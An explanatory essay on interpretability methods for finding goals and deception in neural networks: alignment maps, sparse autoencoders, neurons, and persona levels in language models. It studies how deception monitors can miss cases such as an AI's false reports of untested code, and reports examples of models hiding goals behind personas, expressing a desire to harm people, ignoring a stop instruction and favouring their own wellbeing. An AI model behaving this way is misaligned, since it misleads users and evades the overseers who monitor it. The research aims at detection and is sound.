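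The map is in effect a table of the algorithm's answers, so the agreement is perfect, just as a goal copied from an agent's behaviour predicts that behaviour perfectly.

### Matches with untrained networks

The theorem covers only networks that solve the task, but Sutter and colleagues also found matches for networks that don't. They began with the equality puzzle and small networks with three layers of 16 neurons each. With linear maps, the accuracy for the two comparisons dropped substantially in the third layer. A researcher might conclude from this that the network makes the comparisons early and has merged them by the end. With non-linear maps, the accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer. The most complex map reached over 80% accuracy on a network with random weights, where guessing would give about 50%.

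The exception was an algorithm that stores a copy of the first item and then does everything else in a single step. Its accuracy stayed at about 50% with every kind of map. When Sutter and colleagues trained a non-linear map on only 1,000 examples, it fitted more than 99% of them, but with 1.28 million examples it never got above 55%, even on its training examples. They think the map was too small for the table that the proof requires. So a perfect map can exist even when training can't find it.

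They then studied language models on a task about names. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. The algorithm then outputs the other person's name.

The models came from the Pythia series and had between 31 million and 410 million parameters. Only the two largest learned the task. With non-linear maps, the algorithm matched models of all four sizes with 100% accuracy before training, when their weights were random. It also matched the two small models after training, though less accurately, even though they still couldn't do the task.

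For the largest model, Sutter and colleagues followed the match through training. The model started to get the names right at around step 3,000.

| Alignment map | When the match was close to perfect |
|---|---|
| Non-linear, 8 layers | Throughout, including before training |
| Non-linear, 4 layers | Almost throughout, with a dip at step 1,000 |
| Non-linear, 1 or 2 layers | Only later in training |
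| Linear | Only once the model was fully trained |

The accuracy of the linear map rose roughly in step with the model's performance, as it should in a test of what the model has learned. But it was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy on the task, so even a linear map may perform part of the computation itself.

### What this means for goals

Suppose a researcher thinks that a maze-solving network stores a target square, sets it to wherever the cheese is, and moves towards it. She trains a powerful alignment map, swaps the target between mazes, and finds that the network always goes where her algorithm predicts. This may not be strong evidence that the network pursues the cheese, because she might get the same result from a network with random weights that has never found any cheese. Sutter and colleagues did not test algorithms that pursue goals, but their method treats a target square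 like any other variable.

The theorem also applies to agents that perform well. In CoinRun's training levels, an algorithm that locates the coin and heads for it can make the same moves as one that runs right and avoids obstacles. If a trained network also makes those moves and meets the theorem's other assumptions, it matches both algorithms perfectly. Only the coin-seeking algorithm has a variable for the coin's position, so a researcher could appear to find that variable in a network that ignores coins.

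### Testing a match on new inputs

New inputs can expose a false match, much as moving the coin showed what the CoinRun agent was pursuing. The proof guarantees a map for a given set of inputs, but not that a map trained on some inputs will work on others. Sutter and colleagues describe such a match as a form of extreme overfitting.

In their main experiment with names, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the training data. When they repeated it with completely different names, they could no longer match the algorithm to the untrained model, even with complex maps. A non-linear map still matched it to the trained model perfectly, and a linear map did so fairly well. A researcher who thinks she has found a target square should therefore test her map on mazes unlike the ones she used to train it.

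Geiger and colleagues' reply to the theorem centres on generalisation. They accept that if any map is allowed, a network implements every algorithm the theorem covers. They see nothing wrong with this as a minimal definition, because an experimenter can use each map to control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they deny that every such match explains the network's behaviour, because a good explanation should predict what the network will do in situations nobody has tried.

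Their example is a child who solves the equality puzzle with shapes and faces. If she does this by comparing each pair and then comparing the results, and she can tell up from down, she should also be able to solve a version with arrows. If she can't, she has at most a concept of "same expression", not of sameness in general.

They also describe a circuit that solves the puzzle without comparing the second pair. One part compares the first pair, and another computes the final answer directly from all four items. We can still work out whether the second pair matches, because it does exactly when the answer agrees with the result of the first comparison. So if we allow this redescription, the circuit implements the obvious algorithm. But no single part holds the result of the second comparison, so to set it to "different", we would have to rewire the part that computes the answer so that it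 always gives the opposite of the first result.

Many people would deny that this circuit really uses the obvious algorithm. Geiger and colleagues trace that intuition to a view about good explanations. On this view, an algorithm reliably predicts new behaviour only if the representations of its variables are native to how the system works, so that a new pair of arrows sets the correct representation to "same" or "different". Geiger and colleagues therefore favour limiting which maps count when the aim is to explain, and suggest that the right limits may differ between brains and artificial networks, and between tasks.

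This makes the test harder to pass trivially, but the researcher still has to decide which new situations matter. A network might track cheese in every maze of one size but fail to in larger ones. Whether that refutes the claim that it pursues cheese depends on how general the claim was meant to be.

### Putting a price on complicated maps

Another response is to penalize matches that need more complex maps. The table above suggests this could work, since the untrained Pythia model needed a map with several layers and the trained one needed little more than a linear map.

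Researchers faced the same problem with probes, which are classifiers trained to read information from a network's activations. A powerful probe can learn the answer itself, even if the network doesn't use the information. Some researchers checked how much a probe could memorise, some reported its accuracy alongside its complexity, and others measured how long a description of the probe would have to be. Sutter and colleagues say that this debate was never resolved and that there is no principled way to decide how much extra accuracy justifies a more complex map.

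Allowing only linear maps is the simplest restriction, but it could miss something real. Small recurrent networks, for example, sometimes store sequences in a way that no linear map can separate. Geiger and colleagues add that nobody has yet found a variable stored non-linearly in a pretrained large language model and shown that it affects the output. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps if there is reason to think the relevant features are linear, and otherwise a trade-off between accuracy and complexity.

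### Several explanations of one network

Even without such powerful maps, a match may not be unique. Méloux and colleagues showed in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) that several algorithms can match the same network and that one algorithm can match different parts of it. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that one network and one algorithm may have many alignment maps between them. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions does not by itself show where the network represents each variable.

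Restricting the map between a network and an algorithm can narrow the choice of algorithm. Sutter and colleagues trained networks to compute "(P and Q) or (Q and R)", where each letter stands for whether a pair of items matches. This formula gives the same output as "Q and (P or R)" for every input, but the two use different intermediate variables. With linear maps, the second formula matched better, especially in later layers, where accuracy for the first fell towards 50%.

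An imperfect match can also be informative. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, trained a small language model, GPT-2, to compute "(P and Q) or R". A variable for the final answer matched one point inside the model with about 78% accuracy. A score like this could mean that the variable is slightly wrong everywhere, or right for some inputs and wrong for others.

Li and colleagues grouped inputs that could be swapped without breaking the match. In the largest group, "P and Q" was almost always false, so the final answer was almost always the same as R. Something that tracked only R would therefore look like the final answer within this group. They then added "P and Q" as a variable, repeated the procedure, and recovered the rest of the formula.

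The same approach could help with goals. A partial match with "head for the cheese" might come from a network that pursues cheese in some mazes and the corner in others, as Mini and colleagues found. Researchers could see this by sorting the mazes, but not from the overall accuracy alone.

### Illusions and parasite features

Makelov and colleagues argued in 2024 that a swap can create an "interpretability illusion" even when it works as predicted. Suppose a network's state consists of two numbers. The first is −1 or 1 depending on the input, but has no effect on the output. The second is 0 for every input, but would change the output if it were positive. Let the base state be (−1, 0) and the source state be (1, 0).

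Swapping either number alone does not change the output. But an alignment map can rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees, so that one coordinate mixes the two numbers equally. Swapping that coordinate turns the base into (0, 1). The second number is now positive and the output changes, although neither input had that effect. A researcher could wrongly conclude that the network uses the first number to choose its output.

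Wu and colleagues replied the same year that such swaps are not always misleading. A network may store a real variable along a direction that later layers only partly use. Swapping the variable then also changes something that has no effect on the output, but this doesn't make the variable an illusion. They also argued that the verdict depends on how one evaluates the swap and what one means by a cause. Geiger is an author of both papers.

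Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, revive the worry in a broader form that doesn't require one of the directions to have no effect at all. Suppose a language model records a subject's gender as −1 for a man and 1 for a woman, and its grammatical number as −1 for singular and 1 for plural. Only the number affects the verb. Take an alignment map whose first coordinate is the gender and whose second is the number minus the gender. For "the man", these are −1 and 0. Swapping in the gender from "the woman" gives 1 and 0, which converts back to a gender of 1 and a number of 1, meaning plural. The model then continues "the man next to the counter" with "are" instead of "is".

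This map is linear, so restricting researchers to linear maps does not prevent the mistake. Sutter and colleagues prove that a false match of this kind exists whenever one direction separates the inputs clearly enough and another direction controls the output. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions. They also produced the gender effect in a real model, Pythia 1B.

Sutter and colleagues' other main example is easier to believe than the claim that "a woman" takes a plural verb. When Llama 3.1 8B adds 27 and 64, it might store that it has to carry a one. If so, replacing that stored value with the one from 18 + 11, where there is nothing to carry, should change its answer from 91 to 81. Earlier researchers had failed to find such a variable using rotations. Sutter and colleagues found an apparent match by also allowing the map to stretch and mix two coordinates.

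The researchers then removed those two dimensions from the model's activations, and it still got 98.8% of sums right, compared with 99.1% normally. So the dimensions can control the answer, but the model barely needs them for addition. This is not conclusive, because networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

They also looked at where the model's activations lay before any swap. For genuine subject-verb agreement, activations from sentences with singular subjects already lay in the region that produces singular verbs, and likewise for plurals. For the false matches, the direction that separated the inputs was perpendicular to the direction that controlled the output.

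A researcher who claims to have found a network's target square could make both checks. If the network still finds the cheese after she removes the target, her ability to steer it with the target is weak evidence that it uses the target to navigate on its own.

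## Dividing a network into features: neurons and learned dictionaries

The tests in the previous section start from a proposed algorithm. Researchers can also start without one, by dividing the network into parts, working out what each part represents, and looking for one that matters to safety, such as a part that represents deception. Whether they find such a part can depend on how they divide the network.

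Neurons are the obvious parts to start with, but many respond to things that seem unrelated. Anthropic (2023) gives the example of a neuron in an image-recognition network that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. If a neuron in a language model responded to both lies and recipes, a lie detector based on that neuron would also flag every recipe.

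Superposition is the usual explanation for why each neuron contributes to many concepts. As *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) summarises the theory, a network represents each concept as a direction in its activations, and fits in more concepts than it has neurons by letting the directions overlap slightly. Researchers therefore have to look for these directions instead of individual neurons.

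### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature i has a direction $d_i$ of length 1. Given activations x, the autoencoder computes a strength $f_i(x)$ for each feature, which is never negative and is usually zero. It then adds up the directions in proportion to their strengths:

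$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i,$$

where b is a constant. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, describe the training objective. In one common version, training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x).$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, which increases the loss for every active feature. The analyst chooses λ and the size of the dictionary. A higher λ leaves fewer features active and makes the reconstruction worse. A newer design called TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the k strongest features for each input. After training, researchers usually name a feature by reading the passages that activate it.

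The objective does not measure whether features are meaningful. Researchers hope that people will be able to understand a description with few active features, but *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) calls sparsity an imperfect proxy for interpretability.

### Splitting and absorption

A broad feature in a small dictionary often splits into several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. Leask and colleagues cite the example of a feature for base64, a way of encoding data as text, which split into features for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters. Chanin and colleagues found separate features for words starting with a lowercase "l" and words starting with a capital "L". They don't consider this a problem in itself, because both features are easy to find.

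To detect a split, they train a simple classifier on the best single feature for a concept, then add a second feature. *Tree SAE* (2026) follows the same procedure and counts a split if the second feature raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. The F1 score combines the share of actual cases the classifier identifies with the share of its positive predictions that are correct.

Absorption is harder to notice. In a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, Chanin and colleagues found a feature that seemed to stand for "starts with S", with an F1 score of 0.81. It did not activate on the word "short", but a feature for that word did. The "short" feature's direction had about a fifth of the main feature's similarity to the "starts with S" direction, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount along that direction.

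Switching off the "short" feature had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter of "short". After the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from that feature, switching the feature off no longer had a significant effect. So the model was using the information that "short" starts with S, but the feature that appeared to track this information didn't activate. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language model dictionary they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had published.

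### A deception monitor with a gap

Suppose a model's activations contain a direction g whenever it deceives someone. They also contain a direction s, perpendicular to g, when the deception is a report of software tests that the model never ran. A false test report gives the activations g + s, and any other deception gives g alone. Two different dictionaries can reconstruct these activations perfectly.

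| | First dictionary | Second dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of feature 1 | g | g |
| Direction of feature 2 | s | (g + s)/√2 |
| Strengths for other deception | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Strengths for a false test report | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1.41 |
| Penalty for a false test report | 2λ | 1.41λ |

Training favours the second dictionary because its penalty is lower. Its first feature is active for every deception except false test reports. A researcher who read only the passages that activate this feature would probably label it "deception", since they couldn't tell from those passages that it misses false test reports.

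She sets an alarm to go off whenever feature 1 is active and tries it on 1,000 answers. Of these, 200 are deceptive, including 50 false test reports. The alarm catches the other 150, or 75%. The developers then use the model as a coding agent, and 180 of its next 200 deceptive answers are false test reports. The alarm catches the other 20, or 10%. In a dictionary with room for only one feature, that feature could have covered both kinds of deception, so enlarging the dictionary made the monitor worse.

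A larger dictionary might split deception into separate features for flattery, false test reports and hidden mistakes, with no feature for deception in general. A researcher who found only the flattery feature would miss the other two kinds of deception. Another might look for a general feature, find none, and conclude that the model doesn't represent deception.

In the example, the activations for every deceptive answer have a component of 1 along g, whichever dictionary the researcher uses. A monitor that measured this component would catch all 200. But to find g, she would need labelled examples of deception, including false test reports. Chanin and colleagues similarly trained linear classifiers on labelled words, and the classifiers recognised first letters better than any dictionary's features did.

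### Comparing dictionaries of different sizes

If absorption were a fault that better training could fix, one correct dictionary could remain. Leask and colleagues argue that the features of such a dictionary would have to be unique, complete and atomic (not divisible into smaller features). They call features with all three properties canonical.

To test for completeness, they trained eight dictionaries, with between 768 and 98,304 features, on activations from GPT-2's residual stream, the running total that each layer of a transformer reads from and adds to. They then "stitched" dictionaries together by adding features from a larger one to a smaller one. If a feature reduced the smaller dictionary's reconstruction error, it carried information that the dictionary lacked. If it increased the error, it duplicated information already in the dictionary, and they could instead use it to replace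 its counterparts there.

Testing every combination would take too long, so they classified features by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. A feature counted as new if its similarity to every feature in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary were missing from the smallest. One of them stood for the phrase "make sure". When it was active, the smallest dictionary's error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger dictionary's rose only from 2.23 to 2.52. The smallest dictionary was therefore leaving information out.

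Larger dictionaries are more complete, but their features often combine concepts that could be separate. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six features can describe a blue square by activating "blue" and "square". A dictionary with nine features can have one for each combination, which allows a sparser description that activates only "blue square". An analyst using the larger dictionary might think the network has no separate representation of blue.

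Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations with a meta-dictionary, a sparse autoencoder trained on the feature directions of another dictionary. It described 49,152 features using 2,304 meta-features, with an average of four active per feature. A feature for Albert Einstein divided into parts that included science, famous people, German, and words starting with a capital E. As a check, they gave a language model descriptions of a feature's parts and asked it to pick the feature from five options. It was right for 73% of 1,000 features, compared with 20% for guessing.

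The meta-dictionary explained only 55% of the variation in the directions, so the parts left out much of what distinguishes the features. Leask and colleagues also had to choose the meta-dictionary's size, and a different size might have divided the Einstein feature differently. The experiment shows that many features can be divided, but it doesn't identify the smallest parts. They are unsure whether canonical features exist, and recommend choosing a dictionary's size to suit the task.

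### Repeating the training with a different random seed

Dictionaries can also differ when only the random starting values for training change. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of dictionaries on the same activations in the same order. They then matched each feature in one dictionary with a feature in the other to maximize average similarity. They did this twice, once using the directions that detect features and once using the directions that rebuild activations. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

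Paulo and Belrose found that dictionaries trained on the same model shared only 42% of their features for Pythia 160M, and 30% for the larger Llama 3 8B. They trained nine dictionaries on the Pythia model, and about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the others. Some of these features had clear meanings, so a researcher who trained only one dictionary would have missed some of them. The overlap increased with longer training and decreased with larger dictionaries. An older design that uses a sparsity penalty gave more consistent results than TopK.

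*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found more agreement among 96 dictionaries for GPT-2. It counted a feature as matched if another dictionary had a feature whose decoder direction had a similarity of at least 0.7 to its own.

| Study | Model | Features in each dictionary | Average share with a match in another dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | 30% |
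| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | 32,768 | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | About 75% |

The studies use different models, dictionary sizes, parts of the network and matching rules, so the table doesn't show which of these differences explains the gap.

Gerasimov and colleagues also tested how much the disagreements matter. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. Removing stable features made both the reconstruction and the model's predictions much worse. Removing four times as many unstable features, to compensate for their lower activity, had only a small effect. Unstable features more often responded to details of spelling or punctuation, while stable ones more often represented phrases and broader groups of meanings.

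This is mildly encouraging for anyone looking for deception, because deception is a broad concept. But unstable features were also active less than half as often as stable ones, and a safety monitor may need to detect something very rare.

Unstable features can disagree one by one and still cover the same ground. Suppose one dictionary uses three perpendicular directions x, y and z, and another uses

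$$\tfrac{1}{3}(2,2,-1), \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(2,-1,2), \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(-1,2,2).$$

These directions are also perpendicular to one another and span the same three-dimensional space. But the highest similarity between a feature in one dictionary and a feature in the other is 2/3, so none match at a threshold of 0.7. Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence of this in GPT-2, where the unstable features of one dictionary spanned nearly the same space as those of another. Two analysts could therefore agree about what a group of features represents even if they disagree about every feature in it.

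### Learning several levels at once

Matryoshka autoencoders, named after Russian nesting dolls, learn broad and narrow features together. The analyst picks a series of dictionary sizes, such as 100, 1,000 and 10,000. Training requires the first 100 features to reconstruct the activations on their own, then the first 1,000, and then all 10,000. The objective adds up the errors:

$$\sum_{m} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert^2,$$

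where $\hat{x}_m$ uses only the first m features.

In the deception example, suppose the smallest dictionary contains only feature 1, with the direction g. The squared error on each false test report is 2 if the feature is inactive and 1 if it is active with strength 1. The higher error penalizes the gap in the feature, which ordinary training rewarded.

Bussmann and colleagues first traced absorption in a small network trained on children's stories. In a dictionary with 300 features, one feature responded to female words, including "she", "girl" and the name "Lily". In a dictionary with 1,000 features, the matching feature no longer responded to "Lily", which had its own feature. Matryoshka autoencoders reduced absorption in this network and in Gemma 2 2B. They also did better on tests of finding and erasing concepts, but their reconstructions were slightly less accurate.

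The analyst still chooses the number of levels and their sizes, or how to draw the sizes at random. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that the nested objective doesn't guarantee the same features in every training run. The method makes a general deception feature more likely to cover all its cases, but another run might still divide deception differently.

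### The return to neurons

The neurons of a trained network are the same for every analyst, unlike the features in a learned dictionary. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that researchers gave up on neurons too soon. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped find some of the original evidence for superposition, which the essay rejects as a misreading.

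Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls them its two poles. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. Cammarata thinks much of the apparent mixing comes from neurons extending to neighbouring concepts during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

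These percentages depend on what counts as one job. A neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. An analyst who includes weak activations will find more jobs, and Cammarata warns against treating the figures as precise. In small image networks, one neuron covers many kinds of car, while larger networks have neurons for particular cars. This resembles feature splitting, except that the level of detail depends on the size of the network, which an analyst of a finished model can't choose.

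A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), groups a neuron's activations into roles, based on what drives them and how later parts of the network use them. Most neurons in the model it studied had a single role, or one that mattered far more than the rest. AI agents also wrote descriptions of the neurons. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. That test would probably not reveal absorption, however. If a neuron described as "deception" did not activate on false test reports, the test would seldom show it, because random text rarely includes such reports.

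Each neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) study how neurons affect the rest of the network by interpreting these vectors with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a method for reading out the concepts at intermediate layers. The J-lens averages, over many positions in a text, how small changes at one layer affect later layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that some positions add a lot of noise to this average, and describe a version of the J-lens that filters out this noise.

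One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for both a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs have little in common, but the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John" in both cases. An analyst will call the neuron polysemantic if they describe it by its inputs, but will find a single function if they describe it by its output. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. This is a share of individual cases and concerns outputs, so it doesn't confirm Cammarata's figure of 90%, which is a share of neuron poles.

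Monitoring a model for deception requires a neuron that is active whenever the model deceives someone, whereas changing the model's behaviour requires a neuron whose output has the desired effect. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap tested neurons for both uses. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons were about as effective as trained methods at steering the model's behaviour.

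Even if each neuron is easy to describe, a model may use a very large number of them. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they studied, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on error to 23 models. Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number of neurons needed for each token, or piece of a word, rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. These results concern how many neurons a model needs, and the same group plans a separate test of the claim that 90% of neurons have one main function.

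Neurons may not replace dictionaries everywhere. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that models probably compress many concepts into the residual stream, where the need is greater, but not into their neurons. If so, neurons may be good units for describing what a layer adds to the stream, but researchers may still need dictionaries to describe what the stream contains. Leask, Chanin and Gerasimov and their colleagues all trained dictionaries on the residual stream, so evidence about neurons doesn't settle whether those dictionaries were necessary.

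### What a claim about a deception feature has to survive

Disagreement between dictionaries hardly matters for some purposes. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to decompose models completely to work with more immediate safety uses, including monitoring for misalignment that a model doesn't put into words. Developers can judge a monitor by the cases it catches, whichever dictionary it uses. But "the model has a deception feature" is a claim about the network itself, so it should remain true when the dictionary changes.

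The claim should require that researchers can find the same causal effect on behaviour in several dictionaries. Finding the feature in only one is weak evidence, even if it has a convincing description. Gerasimov and colleagues note that automatic methods have produced plausible descriptions for dictionaries trained on networks with random weights. The claim doesn't require a feature with a similar direction in every dictionary, since one dictionary may split what another keeps together.

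Suppose a model deceives users in 20% of test conversations. In one dictionary, switching off a single feature lowers this rate to 8%. In a second, switching off any single feature has little effect, but switching off four together lowers the rate to 9%. Switching off randomly chosen features of similar strength leaves it at 20% in both. The claim holds in both dictionaries if it is about whatever the one feature and the group of four have in common, but not if it is that the model has exactly one deception feature.

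If a third dictionary showed no effect, the first two results could be flukes, or the third dictionary could be missing the relevant information. Stitching can help distinguish these explanations. If adding the first dictionary's feature to the third improves the third's reconstruction of deceptive conversations in particular, the third was probably incomplete. Researchers also need to keep the part of the activations that a dictionary fails to reconstruct, as Chanin and colleagues did, because otherwise a change in behaviour could come from losing that part.

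Agreement between dictionaries trained from different random seeds isn't enough, because the same sparsity penalty encourages absorption in all of them. Several could miss false test reports in the same way. Researchers should therefore vary the size and type of dictionary, compare the results with neurons and labelled classifiers, and measure each kind of deception separately. They should choose the features using one set of conversations and test them on another, since a flexible enough search can find an apparent match in almost any network.

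A feature that passed all these tests would show that the model uses a representation of deception, but not that it has a goal of deceiving people. A model needs the same concept to warn a user about a scam or write a novel about a con artist. To support the stronger claim, researchers would have to show that the feature influences what the model tells its users, and that the model looks for another way to mislead them when the first fails.

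## Language models: the network, the character or the single answer

Suppose an assistant built on a language model keeps working after its user tells it to stop, and someone says that "the model wants to finish". "The model" could mean the network, that is, the trained weights, which can also write fiction or computer code. It could mean the character that those weights produce when they answer users, such as Claude. It could also mean a single conversation with its own instructions, or a whole product, which adds tools, memory and standing instructions from the developer (the system prompt). A goal may last much longer at one of these levels than at another, so evidence for a goal at one level may not be evidence for it at another.

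### The author and the character

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in many documents. To predict a story well, it has to keep track of what each character believes and wants. The pseudonymous writer janus argued in 2022 that such a network is a simulator, distinct from the characters it simulates, and in 2023 Shanahan and colleagues described chatbots as playing roles. On this view, attributing a character's goal to the network is a mistake, like attributing Macbeth's ambition to Shakespeare.

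Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) apply this idea to today's assistants in *The Persona Selection Model*. They use "the Assistant" for the character that answers in a dialogue and "AI assistant" for the whole deployed system. They think the training that turns a text predictor into a product mainly refines this character, and that the character's traits explain much of what the system does.

Some of their evidence comes from an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code and found that it also began to express a desire to harm people. This makes sense if training made the Assistant more like the sort of person who sabotages code, but would be odd if the model had learned only a coding habit. The wider effect disappeared when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, although the code was essentially the same.

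Marks and colleagues are unsure whether all of a system's goals come from the character. At one extreme, the network could have alien goals of its own and hide them behind the Assistant character. At the other, it could run the character as an operating system runs a program, and have no goals itself. In between, the network might learn a simple rule for choosing which character to run.

They give an example of how such a rule could deceive people. Suppose a network can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The network might learn to answer as Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob doesn't know what happened and Alice is never asked, so an analyst who studied only the characters would find no liar. One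 who studied the product would find that it systematically misleads its users, which, as with the actor and critic, is something none of the parts aims to do.

Another of their experiments looked for the Assistant's preferences outside the Assistant's own lines. In a message, a user promised to set either a task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to prefer or one it tends to avoid, depending on a coin toss. The message broke off just before the result, and the model had to continue it. In one version, it wrote the result that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. The bias appeared in many of the 50 versions. Before its assistant training, the same network usually gave each result a probability of about 50%.

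So training produced a preference that also affects the user's lines. Marks and colleagues point out that the network itself may have acquired the preference, or that the Assistant's traits may affect other text. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

### How long a goal should last

Each level makes a different prediction about when a goal will persist.

| What has the goal | Where the goal should appear | What should change it |
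|---|---|---|
| The network | In every character, and in text outside any conversation | Retraining |
| The character | In every conversation where the network stays in character | Training that alters the character, or a context that brings out another one |
| The conversation | Only under those instructions | Different instructions |
| The product | Wherever the tools, memory and system prompt stay the same | A change to any of these, even with the same network |

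A character's goals should be fairly stable but not completely so. Anthropic's *Assistant axis* describes a direction in a network's activations associated with Assistant-like behaviour. Researchers can use it to detect when a model is drifting towards another character, and can prevent the drift by limiting the activations. Marks and colleagues mention emotional conversations as one cause of drift. If a goal disappeared whenever the network drifted, that would be a reason to attribute the goal to the Assistant rather than to the weights.

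A product can keep a goal after a conversation ends. If an agent saves the note "finish moving the database, whatever happens" and reads it again the next morning, the goal survives even though the weights never stored it, and deleting the note would remove the goal.

### Preferences in larger models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Utility Engineering* that language models have value systems in a meaningful sense. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time, labelled A and B, and asked each model to answer with only the letter of the outcome it would prefer. In most experiments, they asked each question ten times with the outcomes in each order.

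They then gave each outcome an average utility and a variance. For two outcomes x and y, let d be the average utility of x minus that of y, and let s² be the sum of their variances. The researchers chose the values so that the following formula fitted the answers as well as possible:

$$P(\text{model picks } x) = \Phi(d/s).$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so the formula gives a probability of one half when two outcomes have equal average utility. If the formula predicts choices that the researchers did not use to fit it, the model's preferences are close to a consistent ranking.

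As models got larger, the fit improved and there were fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, compared with 25% if each choice were a coin flip. When the researchers asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

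The researchers calculated from GPT-4o's rankings that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models also gave lower utility to futures in which their own strongest preferences had been reversed.

The consistent preferences that the main experiment found are better evidence about the character that answers by default than about everything the network's weights can produce. Mazeika and colleagues also told a model to answer as various politicians, and calculated utilities for each. The utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump had a correlation of 0.13, so changing a one-line instruction was enough to produce a very different ranking.

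### When the format changes the answer

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, doubt that answers to such questions reveal stable preferences. They gave five leading models 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had also answered. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for the full text of an answer instead of its number. These changes often moved a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

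They also asked models to choose between job application letters written to reflect different cultural values. Changing the format so that a model had to give its reasons first had a large effect on its preference between long-term and short-term outlooks (0.770), but almost none on its preference about hierarchy (0.015).

Mazeika and colleagues had made similar checks, with more reassuring results. They translated their questions into six other languages, added typing errors, changed the labels and reworded the request, and the resulting utilities for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini remained highly correlated. The two findings concern different questions and use different measures. If a new format raised every answer by 0.2, the ranking would stay the same and the correlation would be 1, even though every answer would have moved by more than the standard deviation between countries.

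The sharpest conflict is over the value of lives. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare saving a person from one country with saving a person from another, for every pair among 11 countries. With a four-point scale that had no neutral option, the model favoured some countries over others, much as Mazeika and colleagues had found. With a five-point scale, it chose "no preference" every time.

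Adding the neutral option is a refinement, because it separates indifference from a slight leaning, which a forced choice treats the same way. A neutral answer doesn't show that the leaning was never there. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that a model may deny such a preference when asked directly, and training may well teach an assistant to say that all lives are equal. But a prediction based on the forced choices would have been wrong about how GPT-4o answers when it can decline to choose. Khan and colleagues conclude that the answers result largely from how researchers ask. At least for this question, the claim that GPT-4o values some nationalities more than others should come with the list of answers it was allowed to give.

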